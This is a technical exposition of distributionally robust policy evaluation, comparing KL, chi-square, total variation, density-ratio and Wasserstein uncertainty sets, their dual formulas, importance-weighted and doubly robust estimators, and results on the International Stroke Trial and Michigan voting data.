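The formula comes from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for every $P$ and every $\alpha > 0$:

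$$\mathbb{E}_P[C] \le \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{C/\alpha}\big] + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

Inside the set, the divergence is at most $\delta$, so the right-hand side is at most the expression in the dual formula. That gives one upper bound for each $\alpha$, and the smallest of them is the best. The two sides are equal for an *exponential tilt* of the logged distribution, which multiplies the probability of each cost $c$ by

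$$\frac{e^{c/\alpha}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{C/\alpha}]} .$$

The worst case is the tilt whose divergence is exactly $\delta$, unless the radius $\delta$ is large enough that the set includes an environment where every case has the highest logged cost.

In the running example, $C$ is 1 for a harmful event and 0 otherwise, so a tilt only changes the rate of harm. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% takes a divergence of

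$$0.1 \log\frac{0.10}{0.05} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.90}{0.95} = 0.0693 - 0.0487 \approx 0.021 \text{ nats}.$$

The matching $\alpha$ is about 1.34. The tilt doubles the probability of harm and multiplies the probability of no harm by 0.947. At a radius of 0.2, the worst-case probability of harm is about 24%.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example that makes a radius in nats easier to interpret. If the cost follows a normal distribution, the worst case within a radius of $\delta$ nats has the same variance and a mean $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations higher. A radius of 0.021 therefore corresponds to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and a radius of 0.2 to a shift of 0.63.

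### Chi-square and the rest of the family

KL belongs to a family known as *f-divergences* (or φ-divergences), which all have the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,P_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[f\!\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. This form applies when everything possible under $P$ is also possible under $P_0$. The choice $f(s) = s\log s - s + 1$ gives KL, and $f(s) = (s-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. For a chi-square radius $\rho$, the dual is

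$$\sup_P \mathbb{E}_P[C] = \inf_{t}\left\{ t + \sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+^2\big]} \right\},$$

where $(y)_+$ is $y$ if positive and 0 otherwise. For a small enough radius this simplifies to the mean plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations. The standard deviation in the running example is 0.218, so the rate reaches 10% when $0.05 + 0.218\sqrt{\rho} = 0.10$, which gives $\rho \approx 0.053$. The weights in the worst case rise in a straight line with the cost, where KL's rise exponentially.

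The simpler mean-plus-deviation formula can go wrong at larger radii. With a logged harm rate of 95% and a radius of 0.2, for example, it gives 104.7%. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) stress that the positive part in the dual is essential because it keeps probabilities from becoming negative. For costs, the simpler formula still gives an upper bound, because allowing negative probabilities only enlarges the uncertainty set, but the bound is looser than necessary.

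KL is not symmetric, so reversing its arguments gives a different member of the family, which Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood divergence. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, its set contains the distributions that give the observed data at least a certain likelihood. The running example reaches 10% at a radius of 0.017 with the arguments reversed, instead of 0.021. A KL radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distribution came first.

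### Total variation

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to any event. To write down its worst case, one needs the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. The upper CVaR at level $\tau$ is the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of costs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}(C) = \min_b \left\{ b + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)_+\big] \right\}.$$

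If $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost that can occur, the worst case over a total variation radius $r$ is

$$\sup_P \mathbb{E}_P[C] = \inf_t\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(C,t)] + r\,(c_{\max}-t)\Big\} = r\, c_{\max} + (1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(C).$$

The worst case occurs when the lowest-cost fraction $r$ of cases all move to the highest possible cost. Kuhn and colleagues describe this in words as moving the high-loss cases, but their proof moves the lowest-cost ones. In the running example, each increase of 0.01 in the radius $r$ changes one patient in a hundred from unharmed to harmed, so the harm rate reaches 10% at $r = 0.05$.

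A total variation radius is easier to explain than the others. A radius of 0.05 covers any environment in which up to 5% of cases come from a completely different source, as in the contamination model of robust statistics.

The drawback is that the answer depends on $c_{\max}$, even if no such cost appears in the logs. Suppose that the cost scale gives a death 10 points and that the logs contain no deaths. The average cost is still 0.05, but a radius of only 0.005 is now enough to raise it to 0.10. Kuhn and colleagues note that most papers use a *restricted* version of the set, which leaves out anything absent from the logs. In that version, the highest logged cost replaces $c_{\max}$, and the break-even radius stays at 0.05. Two papers that both use "total variation" may therefore give very different bounds from the same data.

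### Density-ratio bounds

A more direct approach is to limit how much any probability may change. For a factor $\Lambda \ge 1$, the set contains every environment with

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{P}{P_0} \le \Lambda .$$

With $\Lambda = 2$, nothing may become more than twice as common or less than half as common as in the logs. Bennett and colleagues use this set for the distribution of the next state, and they let $\Lambda$ vary with the state and action. The worst case mixes the ordinary average with a CVaR:

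$$\sup_P \mathbb{E}_P[C] = \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(1+\Lambda)}(C).$$

To derive it for $\Lambda > 1$, write $w = P/P_0$ for the weight on each case. The cost in the new environment is $\mathbb{E}[wC]$, and the weights must average 1. Every case keeps a weight of at least $1/\Lambda$, so separate out that part:

$$w = \frac{1}{\Lambda} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) g .$$

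The limits on $w$ become limits on $g$. Since $w \ge 1/\Lambda$, $g$ cannot be negative. Since $w \le \Lambda$,

$$g \le \frac{\Lambda - 1/\Lambda}{1 - 1/\Lambda} = \frac{\Lambda^2 - 1}{\Lambda - 1} = 1 + \Lambda .$$

And since $w$ averages 1, $g$ does too. Substituting into the cost gives

$$\mathbb{E}[wC] = \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\mathbb{E}[gC].$$

Only the last average, $\mathbb{E}[gC]$, still depends on the environment. It is largest when $g$ equals its maximum, $1+\Lambda$, on the highest-cost cases and 0 on the rest. Because $g$ averages 1, the highest-cost cases make up a fraction $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of the total. $\mathbb{E}[gC]$ is then the average cost in that fraction, which is the CVaR in the formula. The corresponding original weights are $\Lambda$ for these cases and $1/\Lambda$ for all others.

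With $\Lambda = 2$, the CVaR is the average over the worst third of patients. That third contains all the harmful events, so its harm rate is 3 × 5% = 15%. The worst case is ½ × 5% + ½ × 15% = 10%, which equals the limit. For any harm rarer than $1/(1+\Lambda)$, the formula reduces to $\Lambda$ times the logged rate.

Dropping the lower limit on the ratio gives a slightly larger set, whose worst case is the CVaR at level $1/\Lambda$. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* treats the CVaR, KL and chi-square sets in one framework. The lower limit changes the worst case only when the harm is common. For example, with a logged rate of 40% and $\Lambda = 2$, the worst-case rate is 70% with the lower limit and 80% without it.

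### The same example in all four sets

When every case either does or doesn't end in harm, the four worst cases all look alike. They differ once there are degrees of harm. Suppose 88% of patients suffer no harm (cost 0), 10% suffer mild harm (cost 0.3) and 2% suffer severe harm (cost 1). The average cost is again 0.05. Each set first reaches an average of 0.10 with a different mix of outcomes:

| Set | Radius | No harm | Mild harm | Severe harm |
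|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | – | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| KL | 0.034 | 80.8% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Chi-square | 0.094 | 79.7% | 14.7% | 5.6% |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Density ratio | Λ = 2 | 76% | 20% | 4% |

The worst shift under total variation turns some harmless cases into severe ones and leaves mild ones unchanged, as an occasional equipment failure might. The worst shift under the density-ratio set doubles the frequency of both mild and severe harm, which is closer to a general decline in the quality of care. KL and chi-square fall between these two, and their break-even radii are higher than in the yes-or-no example because the costs vary less.

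Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii in different sets need not describe comparable shifts. In the yes-or-no example, a radius of 0.2 gives a worst case of 24% for KL, 25% for total variation and 15% for chi-square. It is fairer to choose one environment and make each set just large enough to contain it. Take the hospital where the share of frail patients rises from 10% to 30%, which raises the harm rate from 5% to 11%:

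| Set | Radius needed to include the hospital | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | Λ = 3 | 15% |
| Chi-square | 0.44 | 19.5% |
| KL | 0.154 | 21% |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 25% |

All four bounds are well above 11% because each set also contains environments where the patients stay the same but harm becomes more common. The density-ratio set gives the tightest bound here, but the order can reverse at another hospital. Suppose one rare kind of patient goes from 0.1% to 0.3% of admissions and nothing else changes. The density-ratio set still needs $\Lambda = 3$ and still gives 15%, while KL needs a radius of only 0.0013 and gives 6.1%. A density-ratio bound is therefore suitable when everything may change moderately, and KL when a few rare things may change a lot.

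### Wasserstein distance

All the sets so far compare probabilities case by case, and none of them takes account of how similar two cases are. The *Wasserstein distance* does. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand, with the distance being the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. The work depends on a *ground distance* $d(x,z)$, the cost of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $z$:

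$$W(P, P_0) = \inf_{\text{plans}} \mathbb{E}\big[d(x,z)\big],$$

where a plan says how much probability goes from each $x$ in the logged environment to each $z$ in the new one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy for picking up and placing objects that moves to another robotic arm with slightly different dynamics. After the same command, the new arm may end up a few millimetres from where the old one did. It may never reach exactly the same positions, yet they are nearly the same, and the Wasserstein distance between the two arms is small.

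Write $f(z)$ for the average cost of the policy in situation $z$. The worst case over a Wasserstein radius $\rho$ is

$$\sup_P \mathbb{E}_P[f] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{ \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{z}\big(f(z) - \lambda\, d(x,z)\big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. Each logged case $x$ moves to the situation where the extra cost minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved is highest. The worst case therefore consists of logged cases moved to nearby situations with higher costs, whereas under the other sets it mostly consists of the same logged cases with the costly ones made more frequent.

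To apply this set to the running example, we need to choose a ground distance. If harm and no harm are one unit apart, moving 5% of patients from one to the other takes a radius of 0.05, the same as for total variation. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance in which any two different cases are one unit apart.

The distance can also apply to the patients themselves. Suppose that 80% are aged 40, with a harm rate of 3%, and 20% are aged 70, with a harm rate of 13%. For the overall rate to reach 10%, half of all patients must move from the younger group to the older one. The average move is 0.5 × 30 = 15 years, so the radius is 15 if $d$ is in years and 1.5 if it is in decades. If $d$ is the squared difference in years, the radius is 450. The choice of units is harmless as long as everyone states it. With several covariates the choice matters more, because somebody has to decide how many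 years of age equal, say, a diagnosis of diabetes. The data do not determine this, and the worst case depends on it.

### Situations missing from the logs

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) gives an example with two distributions of patients' ages that differ only at ages 55 and 60. One contains an age that the other lacks, so the KL divergence is infinite and no KL set around the logged distribution can include the other one. Chi-square and density-ratio sets can't include it either, but total variation and Wasserstein sets can.

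Whether an f-divergence limit allows situations absent from the logs depends on how fast $f$ grows. Such a situation has an infinite ratio $P/P_0$. If $f(s)/s$ grows without limit, as it does for KL and chi-square, giving the situation any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, $f(s)/s$ never exceeds ½ for large $s$, so a new situation adds only a limited amount. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review of the field, calls it "popping" when a new situation appears in the worst case and "suppressing" when an existing one disappears. Total variation allows both, while KL allows only suppressing. A density-ratio bound with finite $\Lambda$ allows neither, since everything in the logs must keep at least $1/\Lambda$ of its probability.

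If the cost is a yes-or-no event, the KL bound can still hold despite this exclusion, because it holds whenever the distribution of the *cost* is within $\delta$ of the logged one, whoever the patients are. Suppose that 1% of patients at a new hospital are children, that the first hospital never treated any, and that every child comes to harm. If the adults are harmed at the same 5% rate as before, the overall rate is 0.99 × 5% + 1% = 5.95%, well below the 10% that a radius of 0.021 already covers. In practice, the radius is hard to justify, because the divergence between the two patient populations is infinite. The exclusion is a bigger problem when the new situations bring costs higher than any in the logs, since a KL bound can never exceed the highest logged cost.

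Including unlogged situations requires knowing their costs, because the Wasserstein dual takes a maximum over every possible $z$, whether or not the logs contain it. Shen and colleagues assume that the function from outcomes to costs is known, and suggest using the highest possible cost for unobserved outcomes. In the age example, the logs have no patients aged 55. If their harm rate were 12%, the break-even radius would fall from 15 years to 8.3, because moving 40-year-olds to 55 takes a much smaller shift than moving them to 70. A calculation that ignored 55-year-olds would wrongly certify radii between 8.3 and 15 years.

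### The case for Wasserstein and its price

Shen and colleagues' other small example uses a patient risk index, where higher is worse. Two new populations both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the logged one. One has fewer high-risk patients, so it is easier to treat, and the other resembles the logged population. With squared differences as the ground distance, the Wasserstein distance is 2.07 for the easier population and 1.42 for the similar one. The example shows that KL divergence does not depend on the order of the risk scores. It does not show that a KL bound is wrong, because adding an easier population to a set cannot raise the worst-case cost.

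A calculation in their appendix is more persuasive. It uses 51 possible values spread evenly from 0 to 10, with a cost equal to the square of the value. The expected cost in the test environment is 35.58. With each radius set to the actual distance between the two environments, the KL bound is 49.84 and the Wasserstein bound is 43.36. The researchers then move the highest logged value from 10 to 12 without changing its probability. The KL divergence stays at 0.52, but the KL bound rises to 53.07 because the tilt puts extra weight on the highest-cost values, while the Wasserstein bound rises only to 43.72. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from numerical tests, in which the Wasserstein worst cases looked more realistic than those of the reversed KL divergence.

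Shen and colleagues also tried both approaches on the International Stroke Trial, which covered 19,435 patients. They removed half of the patients who were not fully conscious from the training data, so that the test population was sicker. The cost was a score for complications and deaths within two weeks. A policy that treats at random had an average cost of 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. Their smoothed Wasserstein method gave bounds of 0.59, 0.76 and 1.05 at radii of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. A KL method gave bounds of 0.30, 0.374 and 0.74 at radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so its first two bounds were below the test cost.

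This is weaker evidence for Wasserstein than it looks. The KL bound at radius 0.1 missed the true value by only 0.006, and a slightly larger radius would have given a valid bound much closer to the true value than any of the Wasserstein bounds. Wasserstein's real advantage was that it gave the researchers a starting point for the radius. They measured the Wasserstein distance between two parts of the training data and got 0.03, whereas the KL divergence would probably have been infinite. But that distance reflects only sampling noise and contains no information about the patients they had removed, so they treat it as a minimum radius.

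Wasserstein bounds are also harder to compute. The KL dual needs one average of exponentials for each value of $\alpha$. The Wasserstein dual needs a separate maximisation for every logged case, over all the situations it could move to. With finitely many situations this becomes a linear program, but the stroke data had 9,936 distinct contexts, and Shen and colleagues could solve the program only for the contexts that appeared in the training data. As they point out, the result is a lower bound on the full worst case. Their alternative replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation,

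$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{X}} e^{\eta\,(f(z) - \lambda\, d(x,z))}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible situations and a larger $\eta$ makes the approximation closer. They can then estimate it from a random sample of situations. The smooth version never exceeds the true maximum and can fall short of it by up to $\log(|\mathcal{X}|)/\eta$. A small shortfall matters little to someone who wants a good policy, but it makes a cost certificate too optimistic, so anyone using the smoothed formula for certification should add that amount back.

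## Estimating the worst case for single decisions

The KL formula for the worst-case cost needs the average of $e^{C/\alpha}$ under the target policy in the logged environment. This average has to be estimated, because the log is finite and a different policy chose its actions. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate the worst case for *contextual bandit* problems, where no decision affects later ones and the log records the cost of the chosen action but not what the other actions would have cost. The same four researchers improved the method in the longer paper by Blanchet and colleagues, published in a journal as *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2023).

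In their joint KL set, or KL *ball*, the divergence of a member $P$ has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_X\,\|\,P_{0,X}) + \mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{C\mid X}\,\|\,P_{0,C\mid X})\big].$$

The first part is covariate shift and the second is outcome shift. The radius $\delta$ limits only their sum, so the worst case is found by splitting $\delta$ between them in the way that raises the cost most.

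In the hospital example, 80% of patients are young, with a harm rate of 3%, and 20% are old, with a harm rate of 13%. With a radius of 0.021, the worst case raises the overall harm rate from 5% to 10%, as in the running example. The share of old patients rises only from 20% to 21.7%. Nearly all the increase comes from higher harm rates within each group, which go from 3% to 6.1% among the young and from 13% to 24% among the old. This is the basis for the objection that one joint ball is too coarse for people who expect only the population to change.

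### From the logs to an estimate

Importance weighting works for any function of the cost, including an exponential. With $w_i = \pi(a_i \mid x_i)/\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$, the estimator is

$$\hat V_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha \log \hat W(\alpha) + \alpha\delta\Big\}, \qquad \hat W(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{c_i/\alpha}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the average *self-normalised*. The expression in braces is convex in $\alpha$, so Newton's method can find its minimum:

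1. Compute the weight $w_i$ of every row, and pick a starting value of $\alpha$.
2. Tilt the log by giving each row a weight proportional to $w_i e^{c_i/\alpha}$. Compute the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the cost under these new weights.
3. Compute $K = m/\alpha - \log \hat W(\alpha)$, which is the KL divergence of the tilted log from the log weighted by $w_i$ alone.
4. Replace $\alpha$ by $\alpha + (K-\delta)\,\alpha^3/v$, and repeat from step 2 until $\alpha$ stops changing.
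5. Report $\alpha \log \hat W(\alpha) + \alpha\delta$, which by then equals the tilted mean $m$.

Blanchet and colleagues write the derivatives in a longer form, but the shorter form here makes the step easier to follow. If the tilted log falls outside the radius, the tilt is too strong and $\alpha$ goes up.

In the running example, suppose the radius is exactly the divergence at which 5% becomes 10%, and the iteration starts at $\alpha = 1$. The next values of $\alpha$ are 1.20, 1.31 and 1.34, and the bound falls from 10.3% to 10.04% and then to 10.00%. Stopping early would only have made the bound slightly looser.

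Starting too high is more of a problem. From $\alpha = 3$, the first step lands at about −4.4, where the formula has no meaning. Kallus and colleagues prevent this by forcing $\alpha$ to be positive. Si and colleagues derive an approximation to the best $\alpha$ for small radii, which is also a reasonable starting point. Their version omits a factor of 2. The correct formula is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(C)/(2\delta)}$, which gives 1.07 in the example.

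The Newton steps are needed only when harm comes in degrees. If the cost is a yes-or-no event, it is much simpler to estimate the harm rate $\hat p$ under the target policy with any ordinary off-policy method, then find the worst-case rate $q > \hat p$ whose divergence from $\hat p$ is $\delta$.

### How precise the estimate is

Blanchet and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the estimator. With $n$ rows, the error $\hat V_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) - V_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)$ is approximately normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$, where

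$$\sigma^2 = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[w^2\,(L-1)^2\big], \qquad L = \frac{e^{C/\alpha}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{C/\alpha}]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ has its best value, and $L$ is the factor by which the worst case multiplies the probability of a given cost. The variance therefore depends on how unevenly the worst case weights the rows, and on how rarely the logging policy took the actions that the target policy takes often.

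With 1,000 rows and no change of policy, the standard error of the ordinary 5% estimate is 0.69 percentage points. The worst-case estimate has a standard error of 0.97 points at radius 0.021 and 1.5 points at radius 0.2, where the worst case is about 24%. A larger radius makes the estimate less precise because it depends more on the few rows with high costs. If the logging policy took the preferred action only a quarter of the time, all three standard errors would double.

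The theorem assumes a known logging policy, overlap in actions and no unmeasured confounding. It also requires every possible cost to have some minimum probability in every context. For the hospital, that means every kind of patient faces some risk under every treatment. This condition is strong, but the shorter route doesn't need it when the cost is yes-or-no.

A small log can mislead even when all the conditions hold. If 50 patients each have a 5% risk of harm, there is an 8% chance that none of them is harmed. In that case the estimated worst case is zero at every radius, because tilting cannot add an event that the log doesn't contain.

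### Why the weights stay outside the exponential

Si and colleagues report that a 2019 estimator by Faury and colleagues amounts to averaging $e^{w_i c_i/\alpha}$, which multiplies each cost by its weight as ordinary importance weighting does. They point out that this estimator is not consistent, meaning that it does not approach the true worst case as the number of rows grows.

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy always takes the first, which has a 5% harm rate. The weights are 2 and 0. With the weight inside the exponential, each harmful event under the first action counts as an event of cost 2, and these occur in 2.5% of rows. The average is still 5%, so the ordinary estimate is correct, but the formula computes the worst case for a rarer and more severe harm. At the radius where the true worst case is 10%, the formula converges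 to 12.5%, or to 25% if there are ten equally likely actions instead of two.

Si and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the uncertainty set, which in effect also lets the logging policy change. The logging policy has already made its choices, so there is no need to guard against changes in it. The enlarged set still contains every environment in the original one, so the error is always on the cautious side. Even so, a certificate should not depend on how many actions the logging policy tried.

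### Why the weights need normalising

The importance weights average 1 in theory, but in a finite log their average, $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$, is usually slightly above or below 1. Plain importance weighting ignores the difference. The resulting error is small for an ordinary estimate, where an $S$ of 0.97 turns 5% into 4.85%. Kallus and colleagues found that the error could be infinite for the worst case.

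A line of algebra explains why. Without normalisation, the average of the exponentials is $S\,\hat W(\alpha)$, and the expression to be minimised becomes

$$\alpha \log \hat W(\alpha) + \alpha\,(\delta + \log S).$$

Plain weighting therefore uses a radius of $\delta + \log S$ instead of $\delta$. If $S$ is 1.05, a radius of 0.021 becomes 0.069, and the worst case in the running example rises from 10% to 15%. If $S$ is below 0.98, the radius becomes negative, so the expression falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows and the estimated worst-case cost is minus infinity.

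This can easily happen. With 1,000 rows and a logging policy that takes the preferred action a quarter of the time, about one log in three has an $S$ below 0.98. With 100,000 rows, about one in 10,000 does. Self-normalisation removes the problem because the estimated worst case then always lies between the weighted average cost and the highest logged cost.

Si and colleagues used plain weights in their first algorithm. In policy learning, their search for the policy with the best worst case then favoured policies that disagreed with the logged actions as often as possible. Disagreement lowers $S$, which makes a policy look safer than it is, so they added normalisation. Anyone who uses plain weights to choose among candidate policies runs the same risk.

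They also show that the variance of the plain estimator grows like $1/\delta$ as the radius shrinks, while that of the normalised one stays bounded. The algebra above accounts for this too, since the error in $\log S$ is multiplied by $\alpha$, which is large when the radius is small. (Their paper also gives a condition under which normalising always reduces the variance, but prints the resulting inequality the wrong way round.)

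### The doubly robust version

The self-normalised estimator needs the logging probabilities. If a hospital's doctors chose the treatments, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities. Flexible machine-learning estimates converge slowly, which makes the worst-case estimate converge slowly too. Even with known probabilities, the estimator's variance is higher than necessary. In ordinary off-policy evaluation, the doubly robust estimator solves both problems by adding a regression of cost on context and action.

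The worst case makes that regression harder. The quantity to predict is no longer the cost but

$$f_0(x,a;\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{C/\alpha} \mid x, a\big],$$

which is a different function for every $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ is unknown until the end, so the obvious approach would fit a separate regression for each value that the search might visit.

Kallus and colleagues get by with two regressions, both at a first guess of $\alpha$. They start from the equation that the best $\alpha$ solves. With $W_0 = \mathbb{E}[e^{C/\alpha}]$ and $W_1 = \mathbb{E}[C e^{C/\alpha}]$, it is

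$$\frac{W_1}{\alpha W_0} - \log W_0 = \delta,$$

which requires the tilted distribution to be exactly $\delta$ away from the logged one. The second regression, $f_1(x,a;\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[C e^{C/\alpha} \mid x,a]$, predicts the quantity inside $W_1$. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the log into $K$ parts. For each part, use the remaining rows to estimate the logging policy.
2. Divide those remaining rows into two halves. On the first half, compute a guess $\hat\alpha_{\text{init}}$ with the self-normalised estimator.
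3. On the second half, fit $\hat f_0$ and $\hat f_1$ at $\alpha = \hat\alpha_{\text{init}}$.
4. Combine all the parts into doubly robust estimates of $W_0$ and $W_1$ (for $j = 0, 1$):

$$\hat W_j(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat f_j(x_i,a) + \hat w_i\big(c_i^{\,j}\, e^{c_i/\alpha} - \hat f_j(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

5. Find the $\hat\alpha$ that solves the equation above, and report $\hat\alpha \log \hat W_0(\hat\alpha) + \hat\alpha\delta$.

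The search in step 5 updates only the term $c_i^{\,j} e^{c_i/\alpha}$ as $\alpha$ changes and keeps the regressions fitted at the first guess of $\alpha$. If that guess was off, the regressions predict slightly the wrong quantity, but a doubly robust estimate tolerates this error as it does other errors in its regressions.

The equation has to be insensitive to small errors in every nuisance function, a property called *Neyman orthogonality*, so $W_1$ needs its own regression. In the simpler estimator, $W_1$ follows from $W_0$ by differentiation, but that relation no longer holds when $\hat f_0$ is held fixed.

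The condition for all this to work is again about a product of errors. The quantity

$$\text{error in } \hat\pi_0 \;\times\; \big(\text{error in } \hat f_0, \hat f_1 \;+\; \text{error in } \hat\alpha_{\text{init}}\big)$$

must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first guess comes from the self-normalised estimator, so its error is about as large as the error in the logging policy. It is therefore enough if the error in $\hat\pi_0$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the errors in the regressions shrink at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. Running the algorithm again, with its own output as the new guess, makes a poor first guess matter less. If somebody designed the logging policy and knows it exactly, the product is zero.

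Under this condition, the estimate's error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in large samples no regular estimator has lower variance. Two parts are enough for the theory, but Kallus and colleagues suggest using five in practice.

A simulation with five actions and contexts spread over a square compared the doubly robust estimator with self-normalised weighting. The target policy was a less decisive version of the logging policy, and the radii were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With enough rows, the doubly robust estimator had the lower mean squared error in every setting. With about 10,000 rows or more, it did about as well using estimated logging probabilities as the methods that used the true ones.

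The doubly robust estimator could be less stable than weighting when a small log, unknown logging probabilities and a large radius occurred together. Someone certifying a policy from a modest set of hospital records may well face all three conditions. Kallus and colleagues also found that normalising the estimator's weights helped when the log was small, although their theory does not require it.

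Comparing many policies takes more computation, because a good guess of $\alpha$ for one policy may not suit another. For policy learning, Kallus and colleagues do estimate $f_0$ for every $\alpha$, using a random forest to find similar rows in the log. This improved the worst-case reward by about 1% at a radius of 0.1 and by less at larger radii, but the running time grew with the square of the number of rows. They suggest learning policies with both methods and using the two-regression estimator to pick the better one.

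Both papers extend their methods to other f-divergences. Blanchet and colleagues define the family that includes chi-square with an extra factor of one half, so a radius of 0.1 in their formula is a chi-square radius of 0.2 under the usual definition.

### Tests on simulated data

Si and colleagues tested the evaluation step directly. They simulated contexts with ten features, four possible actions and a reward for each, and evaluated one fixed decision tree at a radius of 0.2. Since they had generated the data, they could also compute a benchmark from the rewards of all four actions, which a real log would never contain. The worst-case average rewards, with standard errors over 100 repetitions, were:

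| Rows | Benchmark | Self-normalised weights | Plain weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 ± 0.010 | 0.026 ± 0.021 | 0.029 ± 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 ± 0.003 | 0.026 ± 0.007 | 0.026 ± 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 ± 0.001 | 0.025 ± 0.002 | 0.025 ± 0.003 |

All three estimates converge to the same value, as expected from the theory. Plain weights need at least twice as many rows as normalised ones for the same precision, and estimating from only the chosen action takes about four times as much data as the benchmark. In a single run with 100,000 rows and radii from 0 to 0.8, the normalised estimate stayed within 0.0025 of the benchmark, while the worst-case reward fell from 0.25 to −0.17.

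Blanchet and colleagues ran a second simulation to find out how learned policies hold up as the environment moves further away. They trained policies on 2,500 rows, some to maximise the ordinary average reward and others to maximise the worst case at a radius of 0.2. They then computed each policy's worst-case reward at several radii. They also drew 100 random environments at each radius and recorded the lowest reward among them. The averages over 1,000 repetitions were:

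| Test radius | Worst case, ordinary policy | Worst case, robust policy | Lowest of 100 random shifts, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| 0.06 | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.256 |
| 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.253 |
| 0.20 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 0.246 |
| 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.240 |
| 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.233 |

The robust policy is better at every radius, but never by more than 0.005. Increasing the radius from 0.02 to 0.40 makes it worse by 0.15. For a certificate, the choice of radius therefore matters far more here than how the policy was trained.

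The last column is more encouraging. At a radius of 0.40, the lowest reward in 100 random environments was 0.233, while the worst case was 0.065. A random shift makes some good outcomes and some bad ones more common, and these changes mostly cancel, whereas the worst-case shift moves probability only toward bad outcomes. Si and colleagues call worst-case performance "usually too extreme" as a picture of real shifts, but real shifts are not random either. For example, a hospital that takes over its neighbours' hardest cases gets a shift closely aligned with cost.

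### The Michigan voting data

The evidence from real data comes from an experiment before the August 2006 primary election in Michigan. The data cover 180,002 voters in 101 cities. Researchers randomly assigned each household to receive either nothing, with probability 10/18, or one of four letters, each with probability 2/18. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest listed the household's voting record alongside its neighbours' records.

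Blanchet and colleagues used these records to test robust policies. Their reward was 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus an amount that ranged from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest one. They held out one city at a time, learned a small decision tree from the other 100 cities, and estimated the tree's average reward in the held-out city by importance weighting. Cities differ in their populations and in how people with similar characteristics respond, so this tests both kinds of shift. They tried radii from 0.1 to 0.4, a range they checked against estimated differences between groups of cities.

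The lower percentiles of the 101 rewards show how each policy did in the cities where it did badly:

| Policy | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Robust, radius 0.4 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

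The robust policies did better than the ordinary policy in bad cities, and Blanchet and colleagues report that the robust policies' average reward was comparable to the ordinary policy's. But in the tree they present for a radius of 0.4, the policy chooses "Nothing", the option whose reward varies least of the five, for almost everyone. It sends a letter only to people born before about 1917 or living in unusually large households.

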